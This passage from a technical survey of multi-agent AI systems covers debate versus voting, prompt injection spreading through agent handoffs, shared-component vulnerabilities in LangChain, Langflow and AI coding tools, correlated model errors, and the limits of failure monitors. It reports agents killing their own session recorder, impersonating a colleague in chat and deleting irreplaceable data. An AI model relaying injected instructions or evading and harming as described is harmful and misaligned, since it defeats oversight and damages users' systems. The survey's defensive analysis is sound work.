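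One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows where the apparent advantage comes from. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the average accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 |
| Five agents, after two rounds of debate | 71.5 |
| Majority vote of five answers, without discussion | 74.7 |

Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer, but on average it did worse than a vote on the answers the debaters gave before reading each other's.

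*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* reached a similar result with equal budgets for reasoning tokens. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems built on Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5. Newer models have since overtaken these models too. Such questions also suit a single agent because all the material fits in one context. Several agents may still be justified when a job is too large for one context or can be done faster in parallel.

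Agents given different evidence can learn from each other only if they share it and use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open model on Hidden Profile, a task in which each agent holds only part of the evidence. Debate did better than a pool of independent answers that used less compute, but worse than a control in which the messages did not match the task, and worse than guessing at random among the four choices.

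Evidence is sometimes useless until one agent has all of it. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two results leave the odds at 50–50, but all three give the answer. If a coordinator's summary omits one toss, the coordinator can't answer any better than if it had received no results.

Discussion can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with a right answer gives it up with probability *b*. If *p* is the share of agents that are right, one round changes it by

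(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 30% and *b* = 10%, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66% after one round, while a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. The model assumes that both probabilities stay the same however many agents are right, which is unlikely if agents tend to follow the majority. But it explains how the same discussion can help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones.

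It is harder to ensure that the agents make different mistakes. Agents built on the same model may misread the same text in the same way. The next section covers how this can affect many deployments at once. In the invoice example, a second agent that read the same 20 search results would probably agree with the first, even if it used another company's model.

### Hostile instructions that spread

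Prompt injection can also cross a handoff. A worker that reads a hostile web page may repeat the page's instruction in its summary, and the coordinator then receives the instruction from its own worker rather than from an outside website. If the coordinator copies it into new task descriptions, other workers receive it as part of their assigned task. Shared memory can also carry the instruction to agents that never exchanged a message with the first worker.

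If each affected agent's output reaches *m* other agents, and each of those adopts and repeats the instruction with probability *q*, then each affected agent leads to *mq* more on average. The instruction tends to spread to more and more agents when *mq* is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1. If each output reaches ten others, a *q* of 20% leads to an average of two more affected agents for each one, while a *q* of 0.2% leads to an average of one more for every 50.

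Those two probabilities are close to two attack success rates in the previous section, the average for Nguyen and colleagues' coding agents and the rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 5. Both rates count agents that followed an instruction, but an agent can follow an instruction without repeating it, so the rate of spread could be much lower. It could also be higher if models trust other agents more than they trust web pages.

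## How one fault reaches many deployments

Agents that never exchange a message can still fail for the same reason. Two unconnected companies may install the same library, write the same kind of loop, call the same model or load the same extension, and a fault in any of these can affect both. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several systems fail together because they share a component or design. Attackers have exploited flaws in shared agent software, and in tests, different models often choose the same wrong answer. There is weaker evidence that using the same kind of loop is dangerous in itself.

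| What deployments share | Fault it can spread | What a repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Library code | A bug in particular versions | The maintainers release a patch, and every deployment installs it |
| A loop design | A weakness that each team built in separately | Each team changes its own code |
| A model | The same wrong answers, or the same weakness to hostile text | The provider changes the model, or developers add checks that don't rely on it |
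| Conventions and extensions | A faulty skill, tool or setting that several products can load | The publisher withdraws it, and every user removes their copy |

If the 20-line rule in the invoice example came from a library, one patch could correct it for everyone who installed the new version. If ten teams had each written such a rule themselves, a fix by one team would correct only that team's agent.

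### Ten faults a month, or a thousand at once

Suppose 1,000 deployments each have a 1% chance of a fault in any month. The expected number of faults is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 per month, whether or not the faults have a common cause. Sharing changes how the faults are distributed over time:

| Causes | Average faults per month | Months with no faults | Months in which all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
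| Independent | 10 | 0.004% | Practically never |
| One tenth of the risk shared | 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Fully shared | 10 | 99% | 1% |

In the fully shared case, no deployment fails for about eight years on average, and then all of them fail in the same month. In the middle row, each deployment has a 0.9% monthly risk of failing on its own, plus a 0.1% risk that all of them fail together. Its ordinary months look almost the same as those in the first row, so years of normal operation would not reveal the shared risk.

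If *n* deployments each fail with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of faults is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The standard deviation here is about 3 faults with no correlation, 32 with a correlation of 0.1, and 100 with full correlation. In a large group, even a weak correlation can account for most of the variance.

Whether a shared fault does more harm than independent faults depends on how much harm each failure does and how much work it takes to repair. If every failure does the same harm and needs its own repair, the long-run totals are equal in all three cases. But a support team that can repair 20 deployments a month would nearly always keep up with independent faults, while it would need 50 months to repair 1,000 deployments hit by a shared fault. A shared fault can also take less work to fix, if one diagnosis and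 one patch repair every deployment.

The fully shared case also assumes that something triggers the fault in every deployment in the same month. A bad update to a hosted model could come close to doing that. A library bug is present in every copy, but it causes a failure only where an input triggers it.

### A flaw in LangChain's core package

LangChain's langchain-core package had a flaw in how it saves objects as text and rebuilds them. The package marks its own objects with a reserved label, but its saving functions did not escape that label when it appeared in ordinary data. As a result, the loading functions could treat outside data as a LangChain object.

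OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the most common route for an attack. Prompt injection influences certain fields of the model's reply, and the application then saves and reloads that reply. An attacker could use this to extract keys and passwords from the application's environment settings, and to create objects from LangChain's own packages, including some that open network connections or access files when created.

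MITRE published the official record, *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), on 23 December 2025 as CVE-2025-68664. It lists all versions before 0.3.81 and versions 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 as affected, and rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Cyata, the security company whose researcher found the flaw, stresses that it was in the core package, not an optional add-on.

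An application was vulnerable only if it ran an affected version and used one of a dozen features that save or load data in this way, such as an older form of event streaming. Counting installations of langchain-core would therefore overstate how many applications an attacker could have reached.

One day after publication, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rated exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning a working demonstration existed. Because of its date, the rating is no evidence about attacks in 2026. Neither the MITRE record nor the OSV entry includes figures on how many users installed the patch.

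The patch corrected the saving functions and made the loading functions stricter. By default, the loading functions now rebuild only approved kinds of object and no longer fetch secrets from the environment. According to OSV, most users don't need to change their code, but applications that load custom objects have to add them to the approved list. Extra work like this can slow the adoption of a patch.

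One patch also did not fix every copy of the design. LangChain's JavaScript library had the same flaw, which GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025) lists as a separate vulnerability. In May 2026, OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) reported that some older parts of LangChain still accepted too many kinds of object when loading data. According to GitLab, the release that fixed this also blocked a related way for hostile data to bypass the earlier protection. GitLab adds that applications that convert user input to plain text before passing it to LangChain are unlikely to have this problem.

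### Langflow and the limits of one patch

The other case had a simpler flaw and clear evidence of attacks. Langflow is a tool for building agents and workflows that many people run on a server. One of its web addresses accepted code to check without requiring a login. Censys' *May 7 Advisory* explains that some parts of a Python function run when Python processes its definition, so a request to check code could also execute it.

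MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) covers all Langflow versions before 1.3.0 and rates the flaw at 9.8 out of 10. The record appeared on 7 April 2025, and a public demonstration followed within two days. On 5 May, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2025) reported that federal agencies had until 26 May to install the fix and that an internet scan had found 466 publicly accessible Langflow servers.

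In 2026, a similar scan found about 7,000 servers, according to Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027*. Both scans counted publicly reachable servers, whether or not they had installed the patch, and left out those behind a company's firewall. Better detection may account for part of the fifteenfold increase.

VulnCheck, a security company, has recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on its decoy Langflow servers through three flaws, including the one from 2025. This count covers only decoys, so it doesn't measure how many real servers attackers broke into. But attackers are still trying the 2025 flaw, which suggests that some real servers haven't been updated.

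New flaws also kept appearing. CVE-2026-5027, one of the three that VulnCheck recorded, affects versions before 1.10.0. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks through another flaw on 1 September. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes an IBM bulletin from late October that covers versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. One flaw in the bulletin let anyone obtain an administrator's session without an account. Earlier fixes had shortened these sessions but still allowed strangers to start them.

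A company that installed version 1.3.0 in April 2025 and then stopped updating would have fixed the first vulnerability but still had at least two of the later ones. One patch to a shared program can benefit everyone who uses it, but they need to keep installing updates to fix vulnerabilities found later.

### One weakness in separately written agents

In December 2025, security researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools from many vendors, under the name IDEsaster. (An IDE is a program for writing and running code.) The Hacker News (2025) lists Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline among the affected products. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* adds Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Every tool Marzouk tested was vulnerable, and 24 of the flaws received CVE numbers.

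The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editor. Hostile text influences the agent, which then calls a tool it is permitted to use. An ordinary editor feature can act on the result in a way that lets the attacker steal data or run code. The weakness comes from combining the tool and the feature with a model that outsiders can influence, even when both work as intended.

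This is the best evidence that one design weakness can affect many vendors, but the listed products are less independent than they appear. Cursor and Windsurf are built on the code of Microsoft's VS Code editor, and Cline runs inside VS Code, so some of the overlap could come from shared editor code. Gemini CLI and Claude Code have separately written loops, so shared code is a less convincing explanation for them.

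Marzouk was looking for vulnerabilities, and the reports count flaws in products, not attacks on users. The finding that all tested tools were vulnerable means that no single vendor could fix the problem for the others, though one attack would not necessarily have worked on every installation at the same moment.

The same ordinary mistake can recur across deployments. Hou and colleagues note that developers leave out the loop limits that frameworks offer, or place them outside the path that repeats. Harnesses also tend to shorten long outputs to save context. OpenCode, for example, returns at most 100 search results, according to Barbaste and colleagues. Correcting the invoice agent's 20-line rule would not change OpenCode's limit, although both could mislead a model in the same way.

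### Different models, same wrong answer

Using models from several companies gives less protection than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
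|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60 | 33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42 | 13 |

Counting only questions that both models got wrong matters because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. Chance agreement differs between the rows because most of the Hugging Face questions had ten answer choices, while those on HELM had four.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, after the researchers accounted for accuracy and other features. These differences are small next to the overall agreement, so switching to another company's model would remove only a little of the overlap. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

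One pair of models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A developer who compared the two models' answers to catch mistakes would have missed almost all of these.

Some of the agreement may have a less worrying cause. If the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will agree on answers that are marked wrong. The leaderboards also include many old models, and a multiple-choice question offers far fewer ways to go wrong than an agent's task does.

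More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found overlap in models' errors. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is higher than either figure from Kim and colleagues, but the studies differ in subject, models and counting method, so the higher figure does not prove that the overlap has grown.

For 98.4% of the questions in the same benchmark, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Shared errors partly explain the vote's lower score, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the models make. Weaker models can also outvote a better one, so a vote among a few strong models might still help.

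The 2024 study *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine. Those models are now out of date, but these shared errors appeared before most current agents existed.

### When every firm uses a similar model

Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated judgements would affect hiring across unconnected firms. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a language model at random from the set, about 20% of applicants got none. If all the firms used one model and its ranking never varied, 75% would get none.

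The middle case is probably closest to a market in which companies choose their own models. The same applicants keep being rejected even though the firms share no code and never communicate. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that such uniformity can help applicants on average, because those who receive several offers can choose among them and firms still hire about as many people. Correlated decisions can therefore concentrate losses on the same people even when they don't reduce the total benefit.

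The overlap also makes models less reliable at checking one another. In the leaderboard data, a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Databricks' Omnigent has an example agent whose instructions require a reviewer from a different vendor than the agent that wrote the code. According to Barbaste and colleagues, this rule is only in the prompt, and the surrounding software does not enforce it. Even if the model follows the rule, the reviewer should also run the tests.

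### Copied hooks and shared skills

Coding agents are also becoming more alike in the formats they accept. Barbaste and colleagues compared source code from eight harnesses in April and July 2026. In April, most similarities looked like separate teams reaching the same solution. By July, many came from copying:

| Harness | What it took from Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI | The exact names of its hook events, plus a tool that imports its saved sessions and settings |
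| OpenHands | The format that describes a plugin, and the form of the tool that starts a subagent |
| OpenCode | The ability to load skills from Claude Code's own folder |

A *hook* is a point in the harness where outside code can inspect, change or block what happens next. Nine of the eleven harnesses in the July study have hooks. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can read when a task requires it. Nine harnesses support skills, and eight support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to separate programs that offer tools.

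A skill written for Claude Code can now work unchanged in OpenCode, so a mistake in the skill can affect agents in both products. For example, a published skill for fixing invoice software might tell agents to look for tax rates only in the main settings file. Agents in both products could then miss the settings file that applies only during tests. The makers of Claude Code and OpenCode could not fix this by patching their execution loops, because the wrong instruction is in the skill.

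Copied names can also hide differences between products. If two products use the same name for a hook but run it at slightly different moments, a safety check written for one may miss some actions in the other. This is an inference from the copying, and Barbaste and colleagues did not test it. Codex CLI's import tool may pose a similar risk, since a permission that was safe under one product's restrictions may allow more under another's.

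Shared conventions also spread protection. Omnigent applies one set of rules to several vendors' agents through the hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and Hermes. If a rule check itself fails, Omnigent blocks the action. Without hooks, it would need another way to apply its rules in each product.

Four harnesses now have online registries of installable skills, so one bad upload can reach many people. Hermes sorts skills by the trust level of their source, scans them before installation and can quarantine them. OpenClaw has an approval process and checks where a skill came from. Codex CLI can install the tool servers that a skill lists as requirements. In some configurations it does this without asking for confirmation, so a user may add more components than they intended.

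Agents also write skills. Hermes has a background agent that turns completed tasks into skills, and the invoice agent's wrong diagnosis could become one. That skill would affect other deployments only if someone shared it. Most harnesses first load just a skill's name and description, and load the rest only when the model selects the skill, so installing a faulty skill does not affect every run.

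### Is a common loop a systemic risk?

Outside text can influence the next action of any ReAct agent. An attacker who learns to exploit this weakness in one product has a good starting point for attacking the next, and injection attacks that beat a robust model often work on others. IDEsaster shows the same pattern for weaknesses in products. If most of the world's agents are ReAct agents, a new attack method could threaten most of them.

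An attack method still has to succeed in each deployment, and its effects then depend on permissions. Codex CLI combines command rules, a model that reviews requests, and restrictions enforced by the operating system. Mini-SWE-agent's own safety controls are limits on cost and steps. The same hostile command might fail in Codex CLI and run in mini-SWE-agent, although both loops follow the same cycle.

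The production harnesses also have hand-written loops, so a programming error in one does not automatically appear in another. But at least six of the eleven use the search program ripgrep, and a fault in it could reach all six. The two disclosed flaws described above were also outside the agent loop, in code for saving objects and in a web server. They show that shared software is a risk whichever loop the agents run.

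Replacing shared code with private code can make flaws harder to find and fix. When researchers found the LangChain flaw, one team could fix it for every user of the package. If 1,000 companies had each written their own version, attackers would have had to study them one by one, but most of the companies would have had no outside researcher looking for the mistake. The better choice depends on whether users install patches before attackers exploit the flaws, and the Langflow case suggests that many users don't.

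Using the same loop therefore seems more likely to make deployments fail in similar ways than to make them fail at the same time. The risk of simultaneous failure is higher when deployments also share a model, an exact version of the code or the same broad permissions. Such sharing is growing as more developers import vendors' harnesses.

### Inventories, pinned versions and staged updates

An organisation can only repair a shared component if it knows which of its systems use that component. A component inventory for an agent would list the model and its version, the harness, its libraries, connected tool servers, installed skills and the permissions of each. Trent argues that companies should treat agent tools as carefully as any other service with broad access, which includes keeping an inventory, checking logins and pinning versions.

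An inventory also needs accurate information about which versions are unsafe. MITRE's record for the LangChain flaw includes versions 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 among those affected. The PYSEC entry in OSV lists only versions before 0.3.81, so a scanner that relied on it alone would treat version 1.2.0 as safe. Checking more than one database would catch the omission.

*Version pinning* means specifying an exact version, so a new one arrives only when someone chooses to install it. Mistral Vibe pins the library it uses to communicate with code editors. Pi, by contrast, may download the latest release of ripgrep if the computer lacks it, so two people who install Pi on different days can end up with different versions. Pinning protects against a faulty new release but keeps any flaw in the old one, as with the company that stayed on Langflow 1.3.0, so someone needs to review pinned versions regularly.

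With staged updates, an organisation installs a new version on a few deployments and waits before updating the rest. If an update breaks every deployment, trying it on 10 out of 1,000 limits the damage to those 10. Rarer faults are harder to catch. If the update breaks one deployment in 100, the chance of seeing the fault among the first 10 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

Raising that chance to 95% would take 299 deployments, so a small first group can rule out a disaster but not a moderate fault. The group should also include different kinds of work, since ten agents that all handle short files would never trigger the 20-line rule.

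Security patches leave less time for such tests. Langflow's first flaw was publicly demonstrated within two days and attacks were confirmed within four weeks, so a company that spent a month on staging would have left most of its servers vulnerable. It could take the servers off the public internet while it tests the patch, or test for hours instead of weeks.

Central settings can take effect faster than a software update. Codex CLI lets a company's administrators impose restrictions that users and projects cannot override, so administrators could forbid a dangerous setting on every machine at once. A mistake in those restrictions would spread just as quickly, so changes to them need a trial group too.

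## What monitoring can detect, and how early

A monitor can work during a run, using only the steps so far, or afterwards, using the whole record. In published tests, monitors rarely raised an alarm before a run had locked in. The best methods for diagnosing finished runs find the exact step that caused a failure about half the time, and much less often in long runs.

### What a trace should record

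A trace is the stored record of a run. Both kinds of monitoring depend on what the harness saves in it.

| Part of the loop | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the model | The exact context of each call, after any compaction | An instruction that a summary dropped |
| Model's output | The full text, including malformed requests | A request that the harness misread |
| Tool call | The tool and its exact arguments | A placeholder where an access key should be |
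| Result | The raw output and the version the model received | The three search results that the 20-line rule removed |
| State changes | Files, accounts and database entries before and after | A folder in the wrong place |
| Handoffs | The full message, its sender and the evidence behind it | A guess that reached the next agent as a fact |
| Permissions | What the agent may do, and who approved each exception | An approval that the agent used twice |
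| End of the run | The reason for stopping and the source of the final answer | A crash that looks like a finished task |

A transcript of the conversation covers only part of this list. In the invoice example, it would leave out the three search results that the harness dropped.

A separate list of state changes can make a long trace much easier to read. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of the log's 201 events, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and a list of state changes would have put them next to each other.

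The trace also has to be recorded where the agent can't interfere with it. Rahman and colleagues found a run in which the agent killed the process recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

### Alarms during a run

Zhao and colleagues tested how early a monitor could detect trouble in their coding runs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in, the step after which the agent never recovered. The test used 2,659 partial runs cut from 300 failed and 300 successful complete runs.

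| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the partial runs that the monitor flagged, the share that had locked in | 82% |
| Recall | Of the partial runs that had locked in, the share that the monitor flagged | 18.2% with only the task's name, 28.8% with its main requirements |
| Median lead time | Steps between the alarm and lock-in | 0 |
| Early warnings | Share of failures that the monitor flagged before lock-in | 3.7–8.7% |

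Most alarms were correct, but the monitor missed more than 70% of the partial runs that had locked in, and a typical alarm gave no advance warning. This may be partly because the monitor's task was to detect lock-in that had already happened, so an alarm one step too early counted as a mistake. A monitor designed to predict failure might warn sooner, but probably with more false alarms.

How much the requirements helped depended on the cause of the failure:

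| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with the task's name (%) | Recall with requirements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38 | 42 |
| False premise | 15 | 32 |
| Gap in capability | 12 | 30 |
| Ignored requirement | 3 | 22 |

An obstacle such as a missing program usually produces an error message, which a monitor can detect with little information about the task. But if an agent ignores a rule, its steps can look normal to a monitor that hasn't been given the rule. Even when it was given the requirements, the monitor missed more than two-thirds of the runs with a false premise.

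The 82% would also be lower for an agent that seldom fails. Suppose a monitor flags 29% of runs that have locked in and 2.5% of healthy runs, which is close to the rates in this study. If half of all runs have locked in, 92% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% have, 38% are correct, and most alarms interrupt a healthy run. (The study's false-alarm rate, 2–3%, comes from the early parts of successful runs.)

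### Predicting failure or recognising hard tasks

Other failure predictors seem to do far better. Published ones often have an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

A failure predictor may score well only because it can tell hard tasks from easy ones, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. In their example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that never looks at the runs gives every attempt at the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9.

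The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 possible pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same task and have the same score. Each of these ties counts as half.
- In one pair, the failure is from the easy task and the success from the hard one, so the ranking is wrong.

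The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the predictor uses no information about any particular run. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

On a large benchmark, almost every pair mixes different tasks or models. If *w* is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task, then

*A*(all pairs) = *w* · *A*(same task) + (1 − *w*) · *A*(other pairs).

In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, *w* was less than 0.07%, so a predictor's overall score barely depends on how well it can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

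The difference is clear in about 80,000 runs of SWE-agent with three Llama 3 models:

| What the predictor saw | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the task's failure rate in other attempts | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Prediction within a task improved as runs went on. Short runs drop out of the later rows, but the researchers found a similar rise over the first ten turns when they used only runs of at least ten turns.

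The Llama 3 models are old and failed most of their tasks. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns. In a third collection with 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, because the models differ in more than ability, but it suggests that a monitor tested on weak agents could do worse on current ones.

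Existing tools had the same problem. EarlyEval, a released failure predictor, scored up to 0.72 across all the Qwen3-Coder runs before the agent had taken any steps, when its predictions could only have been based on the task. Among runs of the same task, it scored between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models, to check for signs of failure that did not appear in the models' text. Their average same-task score was about 0.51 for both models. For one model, the researchers could rule out an early score above roughly 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

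Some tests also give a predictor information about the future. If it sees the first quarter of each run, the cutoff depends on the run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends and is itself a clue to the outcome. Automata, another predictor, scored 0.63 when it saw the first quarter of each run, but 0.57 when it saw a fixed number of turns of similar length.

The prefix monitor may also have been responding to task difficulty rather than to signs of failure in the run. Zhao and colleagues argue that it was not, because it rarely flagged the early parts of successful runs. But successful runs come mostly from easier tasks, so a monitor that responded only to difficulty would rarely flag them either. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would be a better test.

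### How accurate an alarm has to be

Stopping a run too early wastes work that might have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to estimate how accurate a monitor must be for its alarms at turn five to help an agent solve more tasks on a fixed token budget. On their main collection, the monitor needed a same-task AUROC of about 0.84 with the larger budget and 0.93 with the smaller one. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

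Knowing which tasks were hard was much more useful for saving tokens. With a budget of two million tokens, one of the two models solved 162 tasks on average when the system favoured tasks with a good chance of success for their cost, compared with 53 when it took tasks in turn. (The calculation used the average cost of each task, which a developer would not know in advance for new work.)

These thresholds apply when the goal is to save tokens. A monitor that prevents one irreversible payment may be worth having even if many of its alarms are false, particularly if an alarm only pauses the run.

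Later alarms can also save tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite FailFast–RestartSmart, a system whose developers report that it cut token use by 15% to 20% by restarting runs that looked likely to fail. It is trained partly on how many tests the agent's code was passing during each run. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, but half of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process* had already locked in by step 20.

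### Judging a finished run

Judging a run is difficult even with the complete record. Rahman and colleagues gave complete runs to six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked them whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, where the first one was.

On SWE-bench, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs but also about 55% of the correct ones, for a precision of 61%. Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failed runs and about 17% of the correct ones. The researchers conclude from F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. The best F1 for detection was 70% on SWE-bench and 88% on Terminal-Bench. But failed runs made up 51% and 75% of these test sets, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored about 68% and 86%. Most of the difference in F1 between the two benchmarks reflects the share of failures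 in each.

Locating the first mistake was harder still:

| Benchmark | Best judge | Exact step (%) | Within three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.5 | 32.3 | 53.5 |
| BixBench (biology data analysis) | GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 79.0 |

The BixBench runs averaged only 10 steps, compared with about 30 for the other two benchmarks, and the result comes from just 38 failed runs. The paper is still a draft, with a placeholder where the comparison of long and short runs within each benchmark should be.

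Rahman and colleagues got better results with Scout, a small model (4 billion parameters) trained for this job on step-by-step labels from coding and terminal runs. Using Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. They suggest that a similar model could catch mistakes during a run, but they tested Scout only on finished runs.

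Monitors also need to look for harm in runs that succeed. The same team's safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, none required by the task. Three-quarters were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored its run as solved. A search for known dangerous text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions, because an ordinary delete command is dangerous only if the files matter. Language models made the judgements in this audit, and they disagreed more about safety than about most other questions.

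### Naming the responsible agent and step

In systems with several agents, diagnosing a failure also requires identifying the agent that made the mistake. The standard test for this is Who&When, the collection mentioned earlier of 184 failed runs, 58 from a hand-crafted system and 126 from teams that software assembled. For each run, human experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

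Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, give an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings:

1. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place.
2. At step 16, an assistant compared the rankings, left out *Demon Slayer* and included the film in eleventh place.
3. At step 19, the system reported five shared films. The correct answer was six.

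The failure appeared at step 19, but the decisive error occurred at step 16. The table from step 12 was correct, so the browsing agent did not cause the failure.

The first methods asked a language model to read the run, all at once or one step at a time. The two newest methods use the connections between steps.

| Method | Right agent, all runs (%) | Right step, hand-crafted (%) | Right step, automatic (%) | Right step, all runs (%) |
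|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7 | 4.2 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Original, whole run at once | 56.0 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Original, step by step | 30.2 | 6.9 | 17.8 | 14.4 |
| EMFA | 69.0 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 44.6 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | Not given | Not given | 52.7 |

The first four rows use figures from Liao and colleagues, who developed EMFA. Their "all runs" figures weight the two groups by size. The original methods found the right step no more often than random guessing, but they were better at naming the agent.

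EMFA starts from the failed answer and traces backward through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forward to mark where an error entered, which steps passed it on, and whether it was corrected. It also looks for groups of steps that repeat without progress. These searches give at most four candidates, and a language model judges which repair would have made the run succeed. EMFA does not rerun the agent to check, so this judgement is only an estimate.

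DeFA links each step to the earlier ones it used, lists suspicious steps, and traces where their errors came from and what happened to them later. When the researchers removed those traced links from the final decision but kept the same candidates, accuracy at identifying the exact step fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. This is good evidence that following an error's path helps separate its origin from the steps that only repeated it.

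DeFA's lead over EMFA is less certain, because DeFA used GLM-5.2 and EMFA used the much older GPT-4o. But the newer model was not enough by itself. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the whole run at once without DeFA, it found the right step only 17.9% of the time.

Mistakes are harder to locate in long runs. DeFA's accuracy was 45.8% for runs of 11 to 32 steps but 17.2% for runs of 33 to 130. Long runs have more plausible steps to choose from, and the evidence connecting an early mistake to the final answer is more spread out. DeFA came within three steps of the human label in 71.7% of all runs, so a developer could still use it to find roughly where to start reading.

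Scores were much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which researchers deliberately inserted the errors. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs, compared with 69.7% for reading the whole run at once. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

All these scores measure agreement with human labels. In the restart experiments described earlier, many steps that readers had marked as mistakes did not affect the agent's chance of success, so a method could disagree with a label and still be right.

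### A crash recorded as an answer

Some Who&When labels also leave out a fault in the harness, the program that runs the experiment. Wang and colleagues noticed that many runs from the hand-crafted system ended after the provider's content filter rejected the coordinating agent's request to its model. The harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs and in none of the others. In 25 of those 26, the harness then supplied the answer. The search used fixed text patterns, so this result does not depend on a language model's judgement.

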